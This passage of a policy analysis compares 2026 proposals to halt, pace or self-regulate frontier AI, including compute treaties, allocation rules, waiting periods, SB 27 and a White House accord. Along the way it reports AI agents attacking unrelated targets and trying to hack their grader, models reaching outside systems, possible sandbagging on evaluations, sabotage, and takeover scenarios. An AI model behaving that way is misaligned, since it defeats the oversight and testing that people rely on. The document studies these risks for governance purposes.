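They cited a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These figures are opinions, and they can't be checked against past cases because no superintelligence has existed. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI's team replies that governments impose strict rules on other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely, so even 10 percent is more than enough to act on.

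### What a treaty would ban

MIRI's draft agreement limits the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a chip's basic arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
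| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Smaller runs | No oversight |

The top limit is below what the industry was already using when the drafters wrote it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one that large. The drafters pointed to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

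To enforce the limits, countries would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second when running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner just under the cluster limit could not easily do a banned run in secret.

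Larger hidden clusters are a greater problem. The drafters thought that intelligence services could probably find data centers with 10,000 H100s, were unsure about those with 1,000, and expected finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of 100 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 117 days. The drafters deliberately set the limit below the level they considered dangerous, so one such run might do no harm, but a country could hide more than one cluster.

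The drafters would also ban research into more capable general AI, a step they called controversial and normally a bad idea. They argued that better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without oversight. Approved runs would use only techniques on an official list. Governments would check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. The drafters thought this was manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

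The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. Other countries could join. Countries that broke the rules, or that pursued superintelligence outside the agreement, would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. The council might lift the restrictions once alignment research had a years-long record of success and there was a consensus that its methods worked, which could take decades.

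The draft may already need additions. It was meant to stop AI development before models could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that once such models exist, governments would need to control how people use them as well as how they train new ones, which is more invasive than controlling training alone. Amodei said that models were already helping to build their successors in September 2026.

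### Pausing first and negotiating second

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty. Eli Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pause is meant to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. One option is MIRI's draft treaty, which the group calls Plan S. Another is the group's own Plan A, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described in *How to pace the US frontier* as an ambitious international effort to control when more capable AI arrives.

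Plan B is the fallback if negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down, which Westover called sabotage. The commitment to a halt is therefore also conditional, but on a rival government's conduct rather than a model's test score.

As a stopgap, Westover suggested several domestic rules on the use of existing models. One would bar companies from doing AI research with any model made in the previous six months, or with any made after January 2026. Congress could also cut the computing power for such research to zero, or to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean (2026) roughly estimated that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power would gain a year. They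 thought this was most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use the year to prepare a more durable agreement.

People at the AI Futures Project do not reject rules of conduct. Lifland supported Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. His main disagreement with Amodei is over how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal.

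### Whether governments would agree, and what they would have to watch

Amodei calls a pause infeasible. MIRI's team conceded in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept its plan. The team offered a staged version that starts with transparency measures, and argued that leaders would go further once they understood the danger. MIRI's draft plan at least answers Hubinger's complaint, in *RSPs are pauses done right*, that pause campaigners had no coherent policy.

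Public opinion has moved since then. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and company chiefs added to it by calling for a slowdown. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge by Team Human that online video creators lead, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements." A slowdown is still less than a halt, and governments can abandon even a plan they propose themselves. Bengio recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan had failed within a year.

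A halt may also need intrusive policing. When Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause at a conference in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban means "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Under MIRI's draft, very few private individuals own enough chips to need monitoring, and companies could keep their data centers. But Hodak's objection would be strong against a ban that limited only computing power, because as methods improved, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines, and eventually home computers. MIRI's draft avoids this by restricting research, but inspectors would then have to watch researchers.

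The team admits that a government could abuse such powers but considers the alternative worse, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

### What builds up during a halt

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) called it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume in a worse position. Karnofsky had a similar fear about a partial ban, because chips and better methods would accumulate while it lasted.

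MIRI's research ban is meant to stop the methods from accumulating, but chips still would, because factories could keep producing them as long as inspectors tracked each one to a monitored facility. If the agreement collapsed, a country could quickly start a huge training run. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, which might force a cheating country to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI. They also pointed out that, without a halt, chips spread to more places with no inspectors tracking them, so waiting makes a later agreement harder to verify.

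### The benefits a halt would delay

MIRI's draft would allow self-driving cars, medical technology and other specialized AI, but it would delay any benefits of more capable general models, perhaps by decades. Some critics fear that development would never resume. On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart once a pause had scared investors away. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

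In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thought a permanent halt was unlikely because people would not forget about something as valuable as AI. She compared those who worry that a halt would be permanent to someone on fire who will not let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on her claim. Suppose, as an extreme version of wolajacy's view, that never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, and ignore any harm from delay. Suppose also that the risk of extinction is 10 percent if we build now and 1 percent if we build after a halt. The chance of a good outcome is 90 percent without the halt. With the halt, it is 99 percent multiplied by the probability that development ever resumes. The halt is therefore better only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 9 percent. If the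 risk of building now is instead Irving's 50 percent, the halt is better even if the chance that it becomes permanent is as high as 49 percent.

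## The view that law should limit how fast AI advances

Some people want governments to limit how fast AI models improve while letting companies keep training more capable ones. This is a middle position between a pause and rules that only govern how companies work. Part of its appeal is that development never stops, so nobody has to worry about restarting it. Supporters want the limit set by law because a company could not rewrite a law and its domestic rivals would have to follow it too.

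### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They said society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely (quoted in Reece 2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*).

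By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed the letter, including Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 signers gave their names and 267 were anonymous. A day later, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

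The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no speed, date or enforcer. Someone who expected a slowdown to be unnecessary could have signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people who build AI want governments to be able to slow its development, but weaker evidence that they want any particular law.

### Why extra time may be worth more now

That September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. He had seen little use for extra time in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment then would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

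Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

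On its own, this argument could justify putting off a slowdown forever, because next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more than this year's. Amodei's forecast of the danger turns it into an argument for acting now. The best time to slow down is while models are advanced enough to be informative but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. If his forecast is right, that period could end between March and September 2027.

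He proposed three steps, which governments and companies would not have to take strictly in order. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had already agreed to do. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. The United States and other democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

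### Five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei published an outline of the legislation he wanted. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train or internally deploy a new frontier model. They would also disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
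2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
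5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Much of this would produce information without slowing anyone down. The power to block training is a major exception. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that this power, combined with the fifth principle, would amount to something close to a license to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubted that anyone could avoid contested judgments, given how immature risk assessment is, but still preferred giving a government this power to letting companies judge their own risks.

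For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could be used to help improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He noted that AI companies have used models for years in routine research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, so a ban on all AI assistance would cover a lot of ordinary work. With a waiting period, no one has to decide which kinds of assistance are dangerous. The company can eventually use the new model for any kind of assistance, but people get some time to examine it first.

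Amodei does not think self-regulation can be a complete solution, because even if most companies operate safely, a single defector could put the public at risk. He also wants states to be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. He added that a company should not escape liability for harm just because it complied with AI legislation, a passage Mowshowitz quoted with approval. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh noted that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

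### Sending all computing power to customers

In August 2026, about a week after the employees' letter, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published four more detailed options. They had spent less than a week on the ideas and called them tentative. They recommended starting with the simplest option and moving toward ones that would work better but be harder to carry out.

The simplest limit is a temporary halt. The government would require companies to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers, leaving none to train new models or run experiments. Lifland and colleagues meant this as a stopgap until the government had rules under which training could resume.

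Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that the supposed customer traffic was real. If penalties for cheating were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might suffice.

A company could get around the rule by treating a partner as a customer. The partner would pay to use the model, generate millions of worked solutions to programming problems and sell them back as training data. The company could also save its customers' conversations for later training. Lifland and colleagues would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on any data from customer use. Their rule would not stop a company from preparing a large stock of data before the halt began, or its staff from finding ways to run models more cheaply.

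A pause has its greatest effect on the first day, when every training run stops. It slows later progress less if companies improve their data and develop more efficient methods during the pause.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A longer-lasting option is a compute allocation rule. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies should use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. In an illustrative breakdown by Larsen and Dean, a company with no such rule uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, so the rule would cut that share by more than 90 percent.

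The publication requirement exists because safety research and capabilities research overlap, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart, especially when the company knows far more about the work. If a company had to publish the code and results, it would pay the full cost of any capabilities research it disguised as safety work, while its rivals shared the benefit.

Publication could also make safety research less relevant to the systems that matter, because a company might keep its best models and methods out of its experiments for fear of revealing them. Auditors could let researchers withhold certain details, such as a model's design. Lifland and colleagues suggested starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it. The government would raise the minimum to 25 percent once the arrangement was producing safety progress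 without too much capabilities progress.

Auditors would check the shares, and the government would measure how capable the companies' models were and adjust the minimums accordingly. A company that wanted looser limits might train its models to do badly on tests of AI research. Auditors could train the models further on research tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, or use AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained them to do badly.

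Small auditing errors matter a lot when the allowance is only 5 percent. Larsen and Dean argued that thorough auditing could limit error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company could use more than twice its 5 percent allowance without being detected. The same error would matter less under the 15 percent cap they proposed in November, because the true share would be at most 21 percent.

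Minimum shares slow companies as soon as they take effect. However, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a constant percentage adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when risks are greater and models can help more with alignment research.

### How much a cut in computing power slows research

Cutting a company's research computing by three-quarters does not necessarily cut its progress by three-quarters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

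progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI models, and compute is the computing power used for research. Suppose the 15 percent cap cuts the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research from 64 percent to 15 percent, which is about 23 percent of the former amount. If labor stayed the same, progress would continue at 0.23^0.45, or about 52 percent of its old speed. But AI models need computing power to do their share of the labor. If labor fell in the same proportion as compute, progress would slow to 23 percent of its old speed. The true figure is probably between these two, depending on how much of the research AI does.

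Tadepalli thinks such limits would work well because computing power explains much of Anthropic's recent speed. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a regulator that can take computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capabilities research. This leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces that to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research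 lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

This result challenges the case for pacing, because nearly all of the benefit in the model comes from more safety research rather than from slowing down. But Gan limited how long the regulator could delay any capability, so the result doesn't apply to a long slowdown. The result also assumes that more computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge.

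### Research with older models only

Lifland and colleagues offered another option for governments that did not want to set minimum shares. Companies would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finished training before using it in their research. Amodei later proposed a similar but much shorter waiting period.

Auditors would have to decide whether a new model's work counted as AI research. A company might describe forbidden work as safety research or testing. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt those activities, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A company could also use the new model on computers the auditors did not know about. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argued that nearly every limit on AI research is open to this kind of cheating. Auditors therefore need to be able to account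 for all of a company's computing power, even when enforcing a rule that does not mention it.

A waiting period has the most effect when progress is fast. Suppose a measure of AI capability rises by 2 points a month. A nine-month-old model is then 18 points behind the newest one. If progress accelerates to 6 points a month, the gap becomes 54 points, and the company is working with a much weaker assistant than it could have had. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research can accept the rule because they expect it to hold companies back very little.

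The wait has two other advantages. The rule delays the point at which a highly capable model, if misaligned, could try to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably have access to a new model before its developer could use it for research, so outsiders could discover problems first.

### A maximum level of risk

Supporters of pacing care about danger, and speed is only a rough measure of it. The fourth option from Lifland and colleagues was therefore to limit the risk directly. Several independent organizations would get employee-level access to each frontier developer and estimate the chance that its operations over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates for each company, keeping each organization's weight the same across companies, and require the average to stay below a set maximum.

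Under a limit on risk, a company could advance faster by becoming safer. If its staff caught a model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, the limit would give the company a particular reason to withdraw the model, which a compute allocation rule would not. A limit on risk could also encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms that needed ten times as much computing power, since the change would lower every company's estimated risk.

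This option would have its greatest effect late, when models are most dangerous and a company would struggle to stay under the limit. It is also the easiest of the four to corrupt. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could encourage high ones to punish a company it disliked. Either bias would be hard to prove because a reported risk of 0.8 percent is an opinion, whereas an auditor can measure whether a company used 20 percent of its computing power on something limited to 15 percent. Lifland and colleagues noted that existing outside assessments, including METR's, did not provide the quantitative estimates the rule would need.

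They also warned that assessments of near-term risk might give companies too little reason to invest in long-term alignment research.

### What 1 percent a month adds up to

Lifland and colleagues illustrated the limit with numbers they described as highly uncertain. In their example, AI advancing at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They supposed that limits on risk could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier developers, they wrote, the 40 percent figure meant an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each.

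Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company's risk of causing a takeover is limited to 1 percent a month and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding takeover for the whole period is 0.99^54, or about 58 percent. The remaining 42 percent risk is close to the figure of around 40 percent. Reaching exactly 40 percent would require a monthly limit of about 0.94 percent. A 75 percent risk over the same period would mean about 2.5 percent per company each month, so the 1 percent limit would require each company to cut its monthly risk by about three-fifths.

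But the transition takes 18 months at full speed, and a successful slowdown would make it longer. The total also depends on how many companies are at the frontier.

| Frontier developers, each at 1% a month | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% |
| 6 | 66% | 84% |

If pacing stretched the transition to 30 months, three companies would each need a monthly risk limit of about 0.57 percent to keep the total risk at 40 percent. A government that set a fixed monthly limit could therefore increase the total risk by slowing companies down, unless the slower pace also made each month safer. It would do better to set a total risk limit for the industry and divide it among the companies. Lifland and colleagues would set the monthly maximum above the 1 percent average, because the early months might carry less risk than the later ones.

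In a footnote to the 1 percent figure, they raised the problem of deciding when a takeover has happened. The sign might be an early one, such as a company's chief executive no longer being able to turn off its data center, or a late one, such as more than a billion people being dead. The early definition would give governments more chance to intervene but may be harder to agree on. Assessors using different definitions could give very different estimates for the same company.

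Even with a clear definition, 1 percent a month is a very high risk for a government to permit. Lifland and colleagues compared it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the 730 hours in a month, 1 percent is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, which is roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse. They proposed the 1 percent limit because they thought US law alone could not get the risk much lower while China kept developing AI.

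### How much delay a 60 to 90 day wait would produce

Amodei's waiting period is short enough that a legislature might accept it, but it would gain much less time than a nine-month rule. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

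The later milestone is probably delayed more because the waits accumulate. Each model arrives late and then has to wait before it can help build the next. The project estimates that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the earlier milestone by about 2 weeks and the later one by about 4 weeks, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and Lifland called the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. One was a start in January 2027, which would require legislators to act almost immediately. A law that came into force after companies had automated much of their research would have less time to work.

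Lifland also assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities." If a regulator took this to mean a 20 percent improvement over the last model that had completed its wait, a company could use an 18 percent improvement immediately. If the regulator instead compared each model with the one just before it, the company could release five successive 10 percent improvements and end up with a model 61 percent better without ever waiting. Legislators could close this gap by measuring every model against a fixed earlier one, or by requiring a new wait whenever a company changes a model's weights.

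In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compared waiting periods with limits on research computing. They thought computing limits were about as good or slightly better because they slow companies immediately, although waiting periods help more in the long run. Ideally they would use both, but they thought the two were close enough that if one was much more feasible politically, campaigners should push for it.

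### Compute caps or safety cases

Supporters of pacing disagree about whether the law should limit computing power or require proof of safety. In September, Amodei said governments could slow the industry by capping the computing power companies spend on capabilities research, or by blocking models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. By November he preferred blocking models because, according to Parekh, this rewards companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows them down. Evan Hubinger, who argued for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023, also favored blocking internal deployment over moving computing power away from research, as elifland and romeo noted.

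The AI Futures Project's emphasis moved in the other direction. In August, Lifland and colleagues said their best guess at the ideal regime was a limit on assessed risk, though they warned that a poor version could crowd out rules that were harder to cheat. In November, Alek Westover argued that the industry should not rely on safety cases now. These positions are compatible because the ideal regime may need a science of risk assessment that does not yet exist.

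Westover mainly argued that nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that blocking models may slow companies too late. Westover also worried that if a bad result could block a model, companies would have a reason to avoid tests in which the model might misbehave, such as cybersecurity evaluations. They might also release fewer models to the public. Outsiders would then know less about what AI could do and might feel safer than they should.

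A cap on computing power has the opposite weakness, because it can favor careless companies. Of two companies with the same number of chips, one might monitor its models closely and train them by a slower method that makes their reasoning easier to inspect, while the other does neither. A cap gives both the same allowance, and the careless company makes faster progress with it. Under a system of safety cases, the careful company should be able to go faster, but only if auditors can tell whether a company is actually careful or has just written a persuasive document.

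Applying the cap still requires some judgment. Larsen and Dean admitted that they could not give a crisp definition of capabilities research and that there would be many edge cases. But disputes over how to classify a known amount of computing are much narrower than disputes over whether a model might escape human control, so the case for caps is stronger when a law has to take effect soon. The law could rely more on safety cases later, if assessors learn to make estimates that people outside the companies have good reason to trust.

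Some of the disagreement is about how urgent the problem is. Westover thought that the Hugging Face incident and recent security failures had already shown that developing AI at full speed was unsafe, and that governments therefore did not need a mature science of risk assessment before acting. Someone who thinks most current research is still safe has more reason to wait for evidence about particular models.

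### When the limits would begin

In August, everyone on the AI Futures Project's team was confident that aggressive pacing of AI development should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting immediately would clearly help, while others thought the benefit would be small or nonexistent. All supported an immediate trial of moderate limits, partly so that auditors and officials could practice.

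If a government waits to impose limits, they may never arrive. The government might change its mind, or people might agree that AI had reached the milestone only after it had passed a more dangerous one. Starting early might use up some of the US lead over China, although Lifland and colleagues noted that a company with poor security may lose that lead to theft anyway. They estimated that purely domestic limits could gain at most about a year.

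Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thought some Republicans might be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

California may be the first to set such a limit. On December 8, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap research computing and impose a waiting period, starting on April 1, 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who had advised one of the bill's sponsors, supported it in *Analyzing SB 27*. The waiting period would last a set time and restart after any change to a frontier model's weights, however small the improvement. During it, a developer could train and test the model, offer it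 to customers and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

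## The view that companies should police themselves and keep going

The Trump administration objects to state laws like SB 27. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that differing state laws would create. The administration wants companies to keep developing AI at full speed while setting and checking their own safety rules.

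Its main example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. So despite its name, the accord covers today's frontier models and has no special connection with the superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit.

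### The case for full speed

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. If a model breaks out of a test environment overnight, the company's engineers can read its logs and change its permissions the next morning. A regulator would first have to hear about the incident, obtain the logs and find someone who could interpret them. Even people who want strict limits, such as Lifland and colleagues, acknowledge this gap.

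The administration prefers to work with companies instead of regulating them, an approach the vice president praised at the accord's launch, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). It had already tried this in June 2026, when an executive order set up a system for the government to check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agreed, as Newsday reported. Companies may well be more open with officials who can't use the information against them. This fits Westover's warning that a power to block models would discourage testing.

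But officials know so little partly because companies choose what to tell them. Under the accord, the auditors report to a company's board, so the government may learn nothing new.

AI laws also become outdated quickly. As training methods improve, developers that have never crossed SB 27's computing threshold will be able to build models as capable as those the bill was meant to cover. Legislators would then have to amend the law or leave those models outside it. A company can change its own rules much faster. Anthropic replaced its responsible scaling policy less than two and a half years after publishing the first version. A legislature could get some of the same flexibility by letting an agency update such thresholds, though the agency would need staff who understood the technology.

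The administration's greatest worry is losing the lead to China. Newsday reported that Trump postponed the signing ceremony for the June order by almost two weeks because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If China will not slow down, any delay in the United States shrinks the American lead, and people who consider a Chinese lead dangerous can reasonably count that as a harm to safety.

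Company leaders add that unsafe products are bad for business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). A bank that fears an AI agent will break into its systems can buy from someone else, so its supplier has a reason to fix the problem before any regulator asks.

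The events of that day give this argument mixed support. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions." Yet the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, despite what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Investors evidently did not think those failures had ruined OpenAI's business.

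Customers also put little pressure on a company to prevent harm to other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The disaster would cost the company $5 billion in lost business and everyone else $300 billion. On average, the safeguard saves the company $50 million a year, which is half its price. It saves society as a whole $3.05 billion a year, about 30 times its price. A company that cared only about profit would not buy it unless courts or legislators made it pay for the damage to others.

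### What the companies signed

The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," is one page of text and a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang signed it. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*), then sets out four layers of controls and audits.

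The first layer is a set of internal controls. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This last phrase is the most demanding in the accord because it requires a result. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems. Those three companies, half of the signers, had therefore recently fallen short of this standard.

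Next, an internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The outside auditor's task is narrow. Suppose a company's control is a program that scans 1 percent of its agents' actions for signs of hacking. An auditor could confirm that the program scans 1 percent and raises alarms correctly, but the accord does not require the auditor to decide whether 1 percent is enough.

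The four layers resemble the way large American companies check their accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the result, and a board committee oversees the process. In finance, however, the arrangement has legal force. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect the audit firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

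### What "morally binding" meant

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation and its relationship with the president, but not a fine, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and names no body to enforce it. The accord also does not specify any test result, capability or incident that would oblige a company to stop training.

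The two sides of the debate read the accord differently. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start." The text is consistent with both views, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

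### The deadlines

The accord had no timetable until December 3, 2026, when the White House published one after its AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. The right-hand column below shows what each appears to leave to the company.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
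| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The choice of auditor, its access and when it finishes |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
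| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place on time |

The dates make the accord easier to check. On January 1, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that has none will have visibly missed a deadline. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. The commitments also require less change from some companies than from others. Anthropic, for example, had already agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

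### The accord against the five tests

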